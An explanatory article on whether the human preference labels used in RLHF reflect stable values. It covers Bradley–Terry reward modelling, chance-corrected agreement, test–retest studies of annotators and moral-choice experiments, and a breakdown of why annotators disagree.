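# Do human preference labels reflect stable values? Noise, inconsistency and the reasons behind choices

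## What is a preference label, and what is it taken to measure?

A preference label is a record that a person judged one AI response better than another for the same prompt. Developers of large language models (the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) collect these labels in bulk and use them to train a model to give answers that people are likely to prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is useful because many of the qualities people want from an assistant have no correct answer that a program could check, as a sum does. Nathan Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives the example of deciding which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. In such cases, developers ask people to choose and treat their choices as evidence of what people value.

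### From one click to a trained model

In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert illustrates a ranking with two responses to a question about the capital of France. Response A is "Paris." Response B adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. If an annotator, usually a paid worker, chooses B, the stored record contains the prompt, both responses and the choice, but usually not the reason for it. The annotator may have liked the history, taken length as a sign of effort, or assumed that "better" meant "more informative". Someone who wanted only the city's name would have chosen A.

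Some interfaces record how strongly an annotator prefers one response over another. Anthropic's early interfaces used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators who saw no difference still had to favor one response. Others use five points and allow a tie. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes HelpSteer3, a public dataset of 40,000 comparisons rated from –3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which removes the distinction between strong and weak preferences.

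*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the standard procedure into four steps. First, annotators rank responses. Second, if several annotators judged the same responses, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer trains a reward model on the result. This is typically a second language model, adapted to score any response and to give higher scores to the kind that annotators chose. Finally, the model under training answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model under training to make high-scoring answers more probable.

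In that last step, annotators influence the model only through the reward model, which scores responses that no annotator has seen. If people chose as in the Paris example across thousands of comparisons, answers with an extra fact would tend to score higher, and the finished model would tend to add extra facts, even for crossword solvers. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the labels themselves, but the question of what the labels mean remains.

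### Where human labels still count in 2026

Human labels are now used alongside two other sources of feedback, verifiable rewards and AI judges. A verifiable reward is a score from a program that checks a mathematical answer against the known solution, runs code against its tests, or checks that a reply is under ten words. An AI judge is a language model that grades responses, often against a list of explicit criteria called a rubric.

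Microsoft AI (2026) gives an unusually full account of the mixture in its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model made by merging three specialist models. Two of the specialists worked mainly on tasks where a machine can verify the result, such as mathematics and programming. The third worked on helpfulness and safety, which are harder to verify. Its reward model learned only from human preference data, supplied by annotators from several outside vendors. Microsoft's engineers combined the reward model's scores with those of AI judges, which they can re-instruct without waiting for new labels, and with automatic checks for constraints such as length. They gave any response that broke the safety policy the minimum reward, however well it scored otherwise. They needed this rule because a prediction of what annotators will like is evidently a poor substitute for a judgement of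 what the company permits. In an internal audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke the policy had received a score of 3 or more out of 5 from the reward model.

NVIDIA's reports show how the balance between human labels and verifiable rewards can vary within one company. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) places RLHF between two rounds of training on verifiable rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps an RLHF stage that uses HelpSteer3, votes from Arena (a public site where visitors compare the answers of competing models) and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses a single stage of verifiable rewards that also covers chat and safety, where human labels were once the norm. Other developers collect no labels themselves. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its rewards from an openly available reward model, so any human judgement enters only through that model.

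The largest laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) mentions workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material. Outsiders cannot easily check how much such labels shape the finished models, and Lambert calls the link from instructions to data to behaviour "largely unaudited".

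Preference labels are also used for evaluation, which involves no training. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes human preference data as a check on whether better benchmark results mean better experiences for users. Researchers also grade AI judges by how often they pick the response that a person picked. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses this measure to test how well judges predict preferences when they try out websites before comparing them. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) also measures agreement with people, but treats it "as a noisy target rather than as ground truth". This caution matters because, when AI judges replace annotators, developers often trust the judges on the grounds that they agree with annotators.

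### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, reward-model training usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses, and d for the gap r(B) – r(A). Then

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(–d))

If there is no gap between the two scores, the probability is 50%. If the gap is 1.386, e^(–1.386) is 0.25, so the probability is 1 divided by 1.25, or 80%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 6.386 and 5 give the same result as scores of 1.386 and 0. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with another.

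Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the gap from the labels. Suppose the Paris pair has ten labels, eight for B and two for A. The penalty for each label is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. At a gap of 1.386, the penalty is 0.22 for each B label and 1.61 for each A label, for a total of 5.00. The total rises to 5.45 if the gap widens until B has a probability of 90%, and to 5.26 if it narrows until B has a probability of 70%. The total is lowest at the gap that reproduces the eight-to-two split. In real data, a pair may have just one label, and the reward model then has to estimate the gap from similar comparisons.

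The 80% could describe one person who would choose B on eight occasions out of ten, or a population in which eight people out of ten always choose B and two always choose A. The formula gives the same number in both cases, so a developer who sees only the fitted score cannot tell which case it describes.

The formula also requires preferences to fit a single consistent order. If B scores 1.386 higher than A, and C scores 1.386 higher than B, then C must score 2.772 higher than A, which means a 94% probability that C is preferred to A. A person might sensibly prefer B to A for its detail, C to B for its tone and A to C for its brevity, but no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Lambert traces the justification for a single score to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives such a scale from several axioms about preferences, including this kind of consistency.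 Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. That seems logically right, but it does not settle how much harm the approximation does, since an approximation can be good enough even when its assumptions are false.

### What has to be true for the labels to mean what they seem to mean

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state three assumptions in the preference-labeling pipeline: the annotator has a preference about the responses, the task captures that preference, and pooling labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

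The Paris click doesn't guarantee any of them. The annotator may not have cared which answer was better until asked to choose, and survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion. Or the annotator may have had a preference, but the instruction to pick the more "helpful" response led them to choose the longer one. Or the labels may have accurately recorded everyone's real preferences, but a majority vote then reduced a six-to-four split to a single claim about what "people" want.

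Ghafouri and colleagues expect the assumptions to hold tolerably well where annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, have settled views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. These conditions are plausibly met when annotators choose between a correct explanation and a garbled one, but plausibly not when they choose between two answers to a political question. A large part of alignment work (the effort to make AI systems act on human values) concerns questions of the second kind.

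A prior question is whose preference the label should capture. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, states that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". OpenAI counted it against applicants for annotation work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, in a paper from the same year, mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Coyne compares these approaches to show that a label can play three roles. It can extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for. It can be evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or it can carry authority, like a vote, because the annotators represent the public. An annotator who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake if the label is meant to extend their judgement, but may have supplied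 exactly what was wanted if it plays either of the other roles. Instructions rarely make clear which role is intended, and Coyne suspects that this accounts for some of the disagreement developers find in their data.

### Four things that go by the name of noise

Suppose the developer collects a second label for the Paris pair, and this time it favours A. Machine-learning papers tend to call such conflicts noise. At least four different events could have caused this one.

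A label may be a slip, made because the annotator meant to click B and hit A, or was tired and skimmed. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Those who described errors mostly attributed them to fatigue and shortcuts, and seldom to cheating. The word "noise" properly refers to slips. If they are equally likely in both directions, collecting more labels will average them out.

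An annotator who reverses a label may have changed their mind. For example, they might prefer an answer with extra history on Monday, then come to prefer the one-word answer after reading hundreds of padded ones. Both labels would be sincere, and their average would describe neither preference. An early post on Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, lists some well-documented ways preferences change, such as people growing fonder of what they see often and the pleasure of any improvement fading.

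Labels can also conflict because people have different preferences. A teacher may want an answer with context while a commuter wants a one-word answer, and each would make the same choice next month. With more labels, we can measure this disagreement more precisely, but we can't remove it, and taking a majority vote hides it.

Two people may also disagree because they read the question differently. Both might want the same things from an assistant, but one took "better" to mean "more informative" and the other took it to mean "closest to what the user asked". The remedy is to rewrite the instructions. Harvey and colleagues distinguish this from ambiguity in the prompt itself. If the prompt doesn't show whether the user wants a word or a paragraph, no definition of "better" will fully determine the label.

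Each of the four appears in the data as one label for B and one for A. Mistaking one for another causes harm, some of it to the annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of managers who treated low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although such widespread disagreement was more likely due to unclear instructions or impossible items.

A statistician might respond to these problems with a better model of noise rather than a new theory of labels, for example by giving each annotator a separate error rate or each comparison its own difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist. They also accept that some variation is informative, since a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. But they object that a response with no preference behind it and a response that depends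 on wording need different treatment, which extra parameters in a single noise model do not provide. A practical obstacle is that estimating how much a person's answers vary between occasions requires asking that person the same question at least twice.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and political scientists developed measurement theory for tests and surveys. It distinguishes the reliability of measurements, which is how closely they agree when repeated, from their validity, which is how well they capture what they are meant to capture.

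The reliability of preference labels has two common measures. Test–retest agreement is the share of comparisons on which the same person gives the same answer on a later occasion. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same label to the same comparison. Together they help distinguish the four kinds of noise. If annotators repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, the cause is probably a difference between people or between readings of the question. If they don't repeat their own answers, slips or changes of mind may be the cause. Yet researchers seldom measure test–retest agreement. One person interviewed by Harvey and colleagues replied, on hearing the idea, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Harvey and colleagues also cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that just 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing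 research reported test–retest reliability.

High reliability of either form does not show that labels are valid. Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate the limits of consistency checks with an annotator who understands "helpful" as "informative" and always applies that reading. The labels will repeat almost perfectly, but they will be wrong for a developer who wanted to know which answer would best help a distressed user, for whom a shorter and kinder reply might do more. The annotator has a genuine preference, but about something other than what the developer meant. If a whole team shares the misreading, inter-annotator agreement will be high as well. To catch the error, the developer has to look beyond the labels, for instance by asking annotators how they understood the criterion.

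Preference labels must be reliable to be a valid measure of a person's values, though reliability alone does not make them valid. If a person's clicks on some class of comparisons are close to random, they cannot track that person's values or anything else.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement flatters annotators, because two people who click at random will still match on half of all two-way choices. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa. Say that two annotators judge the same 100 comparisons, with these results:

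| | Second annotator picks left | Second annotator picks right |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks left | 35 | 15 |
| First annotator picks right | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 35 + 35 comparisons, or 70%. Each picked the left response half the time, so if their choices had nothing to do with each other they would both pick left on 25% of comparisons and both pick right on another 25%. Chance alone gives 50%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

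kappa = (0.70 – 0.50) / (1 – 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. Two annotators who each call 90% of responses harmless will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so 82% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.

There is no accepted threshold for a good kappa, and for preferences it is unclear whether higher is better. Coyne points out that if the labels should represent the range of views in a population, a developer has no reason to expect much agreement, and a team that selects annotators for agreement will lose the range of views it set out to measure.

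### How to recognise a stable value

A stable value here means a concern that guides a person's judgements across occasions, wordings and cases. In reinforcement learning, "value" also means a numerical estimate of future reward. Philosophers disagree about what makes a concern truly a person's own, but the practical tests for one are less disputed. Ghafouri and colleagues take four from survey research: genuine preferences tend to last, stay the same when questions are reworded, fit with related attitudes and predict what people do.

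Suppose an annotator picks a frank critique of a draft essay over a flattering one. If that choice reflects a stable value, the annotator should make the same choice some months later, whether the question asks for the "better" response or the one "more useful to the writer", and whichever response appears on the left. The annotator should also lean towards frankness about a business plan or a poem, and should keep using the assistant that gives frank answers when the draft is their own. That last test is the hardest to run and probably the most informative, because an annotator judging a stranger's draft doesn't have to take the criticism.

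A person can pass these tests to varying degrees, and failing one does not always mean that their values are unstable. Someone may choose "Paris." while doing a crossword and the longer answer while helping a child with homework. The two labels look inconsistent, but both times the person wanted an answer that suited the purpose. Consistent labels can also mislead, since an annotator who always interprets "helpful" in the same unintended way can easily pass the test of stability over time.

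Even the simplest of the tests requires data that developers seldom collect. Ghafouri and colleagues had to choose their two datasets with this in mind, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the more widely used ones.

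## Does the same person choose the same response twice?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people like a chatbot to draw on what it knows about them, and includes one of the few experiments to collect such data. The researchers hired 87 people through Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. Each supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT, along with a profile of their habits and recent activities. For each question, a language model wrote one answer with access to the profile and one without. The participant then said which they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day, and strongly preferred a generic schedule to one built around noon, their most productive time according to the profile.

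Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68.0%). Choosing at random would have given about 50%. They repeated their choice more often where they had first answered "much better" (34 of 46, or 73.9%) than where they had answered "slightly better" (17 of 29, or 58.6%).

One might have expected a higher figure, because the design favoured consistency. Participants judged answers to their own questions, whereas paid annotators usually judge answers to a stranger's prompts. The researchers had also used a language model to select, from about 100 pairs per person, the 15 that differed most substantially. But the answers differed mainly in how they used personal information, and few people may have settled views about that.

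The sample is too small for a precise figure. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and the uncertainty is greater than that because only ten people made the comparisons. The gap between "much" and "slightly" is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

People may have reversed fewer than 32% of their choices. All 75 first answers favoured one response, but on the repeat participants could also answer "about the same". The researchers counted a match only when someone preferred the same response both times, so they presumably treated "about the same" as a mismatch. They do not say how many of the 24 mismatches were ties. In the main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If ties were equally common on the repeat, they would account for 13 or 14 of the mismatches, leaving 10 or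 11 reversals.

Other retests of choices between AI responses are hard to find. For *AttuneBench*, a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) asked one annotator to predict their own judgements of a conversation from some weeks earlier. The annotator matched 60.0% of their choices between replies and 80.5% of their yes/no judgements. Neither figure is corrected for chance, and both are weak evidence because they come from one person and one conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues found some repeated ratings in PRISM, a public dataset, but those are scores for individual responses, not choices between them.

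Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, looked more closely at the 56 language-processing papers mentioned earlier. More than half concern machine translation. Fifteen give too little information to tell how long the researchers waited before repeating an item. In most of the others, the researchers repeated it within the same session, when annotators might remember their first answer. The two papers that tested gaps of different lengths both found that people became less consistent as the gap grew. A retest within one session therefore probably overstates how stable the labels are.

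### What 68% implies about a single label

A retest rate is not an error rate. Two answers can match because both reflect the person's real preference or because both miss it. Suppose that each answer misses with probability e, independently of the other. (This e is an error rate, and has nothing to do with the constant in the Bradley–Terry formula.) Both answers are right with probability (1 – e)² and both are wrong with probability e², so

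agreement = (1 – e)² + e²

If the error rate e is 0.20, agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the observed figure. So a person who contradicts themselves on about a third of pairs may be giving the wrong answer only a fifth of the time, because a mistake on only one of the two occasions produces a mismatch. The same calculation gives an error rate of 0.15 for "much better" and 0.29 for "slightly better".

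The difference matters when researchers treat retest agreement as a ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its reward model predicted 72.8% of "much better" choices, and describes this as approaching the participants' 73.9% consistency. But if 15% of labels are mistakes, a model that always predicted participants' real preferences would match about 85% of the labels. By that estimate, the reward model could still improve by about 12 percentage points.

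The calculation assumes that the person has a settled preference on every pair, that it does not change in three days, that every answer has the same chance of being wrong, that the two errors are independent, and that there are only two possible answers. Any of these could be wrong. If 13 or 14 of the mismatches were ties, people chose the same side in about 83% of the cases where they chose a side, and e falls to 0.09. Memory could instead make e look too small, because someone who recalls their first answer may repeat a mistake, which raises agreement.

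The assumption of a settled preference matters most. Suppose people had firm views on 36% of the pairs and always repeated them, but had no view on the other 64% and picked at random. They would match on all of the 36% and half of the 64%, which again comes to 68%. The result would also be 68% if nobody made mistakes but people changed their minds about 32% of the pairs. Two answers per pair are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

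### Asking up to twenty times

Research on moral choices offers many more repeated choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. This task is quite different from comparing chatbot answers, but both ask people to choose between two options, and researchers use both kinds of choices to train AI systems to reflect people's values.

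The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them. Participants judged 60 cases per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the cases appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study, so some people judged the same case twenty times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to make repeats harder to recognise. They analysed judgments from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

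When nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. In controversial cases, they departed from it about 10–18% of the time according to the paper's summary, though the results for individual cases range from 10% to 14%. Some participants always gave the same answer to a controversial case, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six repeated cases. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study of dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which 8–20% of participants switched sides on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

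These figures are not directly comparable with the 68%, because Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people gave their own usual answer. This usually produces a higher figure than measuring how often two answers match. Someone who picks the same patient on 86% of occasions will give matching answers on two random occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). After accounting for some people being much steadier than others, the average retest agreement on the second study's controversial cases is roughly 80%. That is still higher than for the chatbot answers, but the kidney cases had no "about the same" option, which would have given people another way to change their answer.

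Misclicks are an unlikely cause of the inconsistent choices. In the second study, participants saw a window to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste is also an unlikely cause, because people spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice. In one controversial case, they took an average of 13.7 seconds over these answers and 9.1 seconds over the others. The number of features on which the patients differed also explained little of the inconsistency.

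The best explanation for why people changed their choices was that some decisions were close. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature, then added up the weights to score each patient's priority. On controversial cases, choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (stability and the gap between scores had a correlation of 0.43), which is roughly what the model predicts.

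A person who wavers on a close call may be indifferent. If two patients seem equally deserving, choosing one on Monday and the other on Thursday is compatible with stable values. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but point out that the patients would not be indifferent to the choice. They also note that it is hard to learn a person's values from choices because close calls, which carry the most information about how someone trades one consideration against another, also get the least reliable answers.

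*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving annotators repeated items and tying their pay to how often they repeat their earlier choices. The theory behind this assumes that a fully committed annotator will be highly consistent over time. But if people waver most on hard comparisons, and think longest about them, the rule could penalise careful annotators who happen to receive difficult pairs. It could also reward annotators who always choose the longer answer.

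### Random variation or a changed mind?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate momentary lapses from real changes of mind with a larger version of the kidney experiment. They analysed 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart on average. Each session again had 60 cases, including six that appeared twice in every session. These six ranged from the easiest, where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, to the hardest, where four features favoured each. People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often on the harder ones.

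To look for a change of mind, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to all 60 of a person's answers from each session, estimating how much each feature counted for that person at the time. They then used the models from different sessions to predict choices between the same 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how often the predictions agreed, with a correction for chance similar to Cohen's kappa. The predictions will differ for many patients if someone puts waiting time first in one session and dependants first in the next, but should mostly agree if the person applies the same weights throughout and only occasionally lapses, even though some individual answers change.

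Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| | Models agree across sessions | Models differ across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers mostly stable | 147 people | 49 people |
| Repeated answers less stable | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people whose answers varied while their models stayed stable look most like people with settled values whose answers vary somewhat at random. They tended to consider many features in every session. The 49 whose answers were stable while their models changed came to rely on fewer features over time, as did many of the 147 who were stable on both measures. For the 153 who were unstable on both, the estimated weights changed considerably between sessions.

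Splitting a group at the median puts half of it in the "unstable" category however stable everyone is, so the split doesn't show that half of the participants changed their values. Random lapses can also look like a change of mind, because a model fitted to 60 partly erratic answers will estimate the weights badly, and differently each time.

Boerstler and colleagues had earlier measured how often models fitted to separate sessions disagree even when the decision-maker is perfectly consistent. They simulated a decision-maker who followed one fixed rule without lapses, and fitted a separate model to its answers in each session. In the second study, those models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Models of a real person's separate sessions agreed on 79.6%, so more than half of the shortfall from perfect agreement would have appeared even with perfectly consistent participants. Models of different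 people agreed on 73.4%, but each of those models used all of a person's sessions, while the models comparing a person with themselves used one session each. Models fitted to less data are less reliable, so the small gap between 79.6% and 73.4% probably understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others.

The timing of changes in people's answers is better evidence that their values really change. If answers only fluctuated around fixed values, models trained on sessions more than a week apart should agree as well as models trained on sessions two days apart. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the gap grew, although the correlation was weak (–0.12). They also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. Noise alone would cause prediction errors, but the errors should not increase over time. For the people who were unstable on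 both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests.

People who were unstable on both measures were also the hardest to predict overall. When the researchers trained a separate neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model on each person's answers, the error rate on unseen answers averaged 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable on both measures. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can correctly predict two contradictory answers to the same question. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models for every group.

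Even a real change can have more than one cause. People who relied on fewer features as the sessions went on may have been tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Their earlier answers are the better guide to their values in the first case, and their later answers in the second. Either case would produce the same sequence of choices. Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices, and conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

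### Is describing steadier than preferring?

If much of the inconsistency comes from weighing one consideration against another, people should be more consistent when they only have to describe what they see. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on this. Eight annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, first overall and then, a day later, separately for meaning and form. In each round, each annotator rated three pairs twice, the second time with the left and right responses swapped. Every repeated rating, 24 for each kind of similarity, fell within one point of the original.

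This looks much better than 68%, but most of the difference could come from how the researchers measured it. Ratings within one point of each other on a five-point scale are fairly easy to get, since even two different annotators gave them on 78–84% of pairs. Annotators repeated their exact rating 16 times out of 24 for overall similarity (67%), 18 times for form (75%) and 19 times for meaning (79%). Matching exactly on five points is harder than choosing the same side twice, but the annotators had the advantage of seeing the repeats in the same session, with as few as 12 items in between, while the participants in the memory study had waited three days.

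Descriptive judgements seem less steady over a longer gap. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 online workers label short texts, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, and then label them again two weeks later. Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. Even the most consistent worker managed only 81.5%, so a few careless people cannot explain the result. In the two tasks about language and meaning, workers were 80.5% consistent when deciding whether a word such as "it" referred to anything and 72.6% consistent when deciding whether one sentence followed from another. They were 74.4% consistent on whether a text was offensive, which depends more on personal values, and 69.2% consistent on whether its tone was positive, negative or neutral.

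Abercrombie and colleagues expected consistency on the two social tasks, offensiveness and tone, to differ from consistency on the two linguistic ones, but found no such pattern. The comparison is imperfect because sentence logic and tone each had three possible labels, which makes a chance match less likely than in the other tasks, which had two. Still, people were about as inconsistent on hard questions of logic as on hard questions of offensiveness. Together with the kidney studies, this suggests that the difficulty of a judgement affects consistency more than whether it is a description or a preference. A direct test would have the same people describe and choose between the same pairs of responses twice, several days apart, with hard and easy cases of each task.

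## How often do different people agree, and why do they disagree?

People often disagreed in some of the earliest experiments with RLHF on language models. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), hired annotators picked the best of four texts. When the researchers did the task themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the annotators on 38% of choices in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarization task.

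Later projects had annotators compare responses in pairs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that hired annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers 73%. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest, where one came from a person and the other from a weaker model. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. This may be because some pointed out things that others had missed, or because the less confident gave way.

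In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had chosen them partly because they agreed with its researchers. A second group, hired without that screening, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening does not seem to explain the agreement. Anthropic did not select its annotators for agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company's researchers agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time, and describes this as poor.

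Newer figures vary just as widely. The student annotators for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. In *SHARD* (2026), three online workers who compared 50 pairs for helpfulness reached a kappa of 0.48. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), Jha found that two experts gave different labels to the same pair 50.1% of the time in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons.

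### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The 72% agreement in 2020 and the 50% in 2026 are not directly comparable, because Jha's experts could call a pair a tie, which gave them another way to disagree.

The effect of ties is easiest to see within a single project. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers. They agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties left out. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) uses a third method, which gives half a point when one annotator calls a tie and the other prefers one answer. Its annotators scored 72%, but two people choosing at random among the three options would score 56% (a third of a point from full matches and two ninths from half matches).

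A rough correction for chance, which assumes that random annotators would use all the options equally, changes the order of the results:

| Task | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four texts (2019) | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Better of two summaries (2020) | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Chatbot answers, ties counted (2023) | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Chatbot answers, ties left out (2023) | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
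| Chatbot answers, half points for ties (2023) | 72% | 56% | 0.37 |

After correcting for chance, the 60% agreement from 2019 looks slightly better than the 72% from 2020. But the correction can't adjust for how hard the pairs were to judge. Corrected agreement on the same chatbot answers is 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without them, because leaving out ties removes many of the pairs that people found hard to separate. Projects also differ in which pairs they keep. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons on which the annotator expressed more than the weakest available preference, while other projects kept close calls.

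Measured agreement also depends on whose ratings researchers compare. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compares each of 468 online workers with the average of the others who rated the same AI response. Agreement was 0.320 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. An AI judge scored 0.583 against the human average. A judge that has learned to predict the average will match it more closely than any individual with views of their own, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean the judge was better at the task than people were.

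MultiPref was designed to compare types of annotator. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary online workers judged each pair of responses. Jha found that the experts and the workers picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two workers. This could happen by chance even if experts and workers have the same preferences. If a population is evenly divided about a pair, two experts may both choose A while two workers both choose B. To isolate the effect of expertise, one would have to compare the 9.2% with the rate for randomly chosen pairs of annotators.

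Averaging can hide these disagreements. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref using the experts' labels and then the workers' labels, and the order was the same. But the models' win rates differed by a couple of percentage points between the two groups, and Jha estimates that differences of that size would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time. A reward model learns from labels on individual pairs, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that its training data is reliable.

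### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of why annotators disagree. It uses the individual labels from MultiPref and from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset whose public version had left out the pairs with the most disagreement. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point difference between two responses' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

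Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator had chosen either a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises a clash between two strong preferences more than a clash between two weak ones, and it was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The two percentages are hard to compare because the annotators did different tasks and a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter.

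The researchers then read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten possible causes of disagreement, in four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
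| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Asked about physically disciplining a pet, one response objects and the other suggests ways | 16% | 0% |
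| Refusals | Capability | One response attempts a sum with oddly spelled numbers and the other says it is impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | One response helps design a game about overthrowing the US government and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | Two responses to a mathematical question name different algorithms | 14% | 24% |

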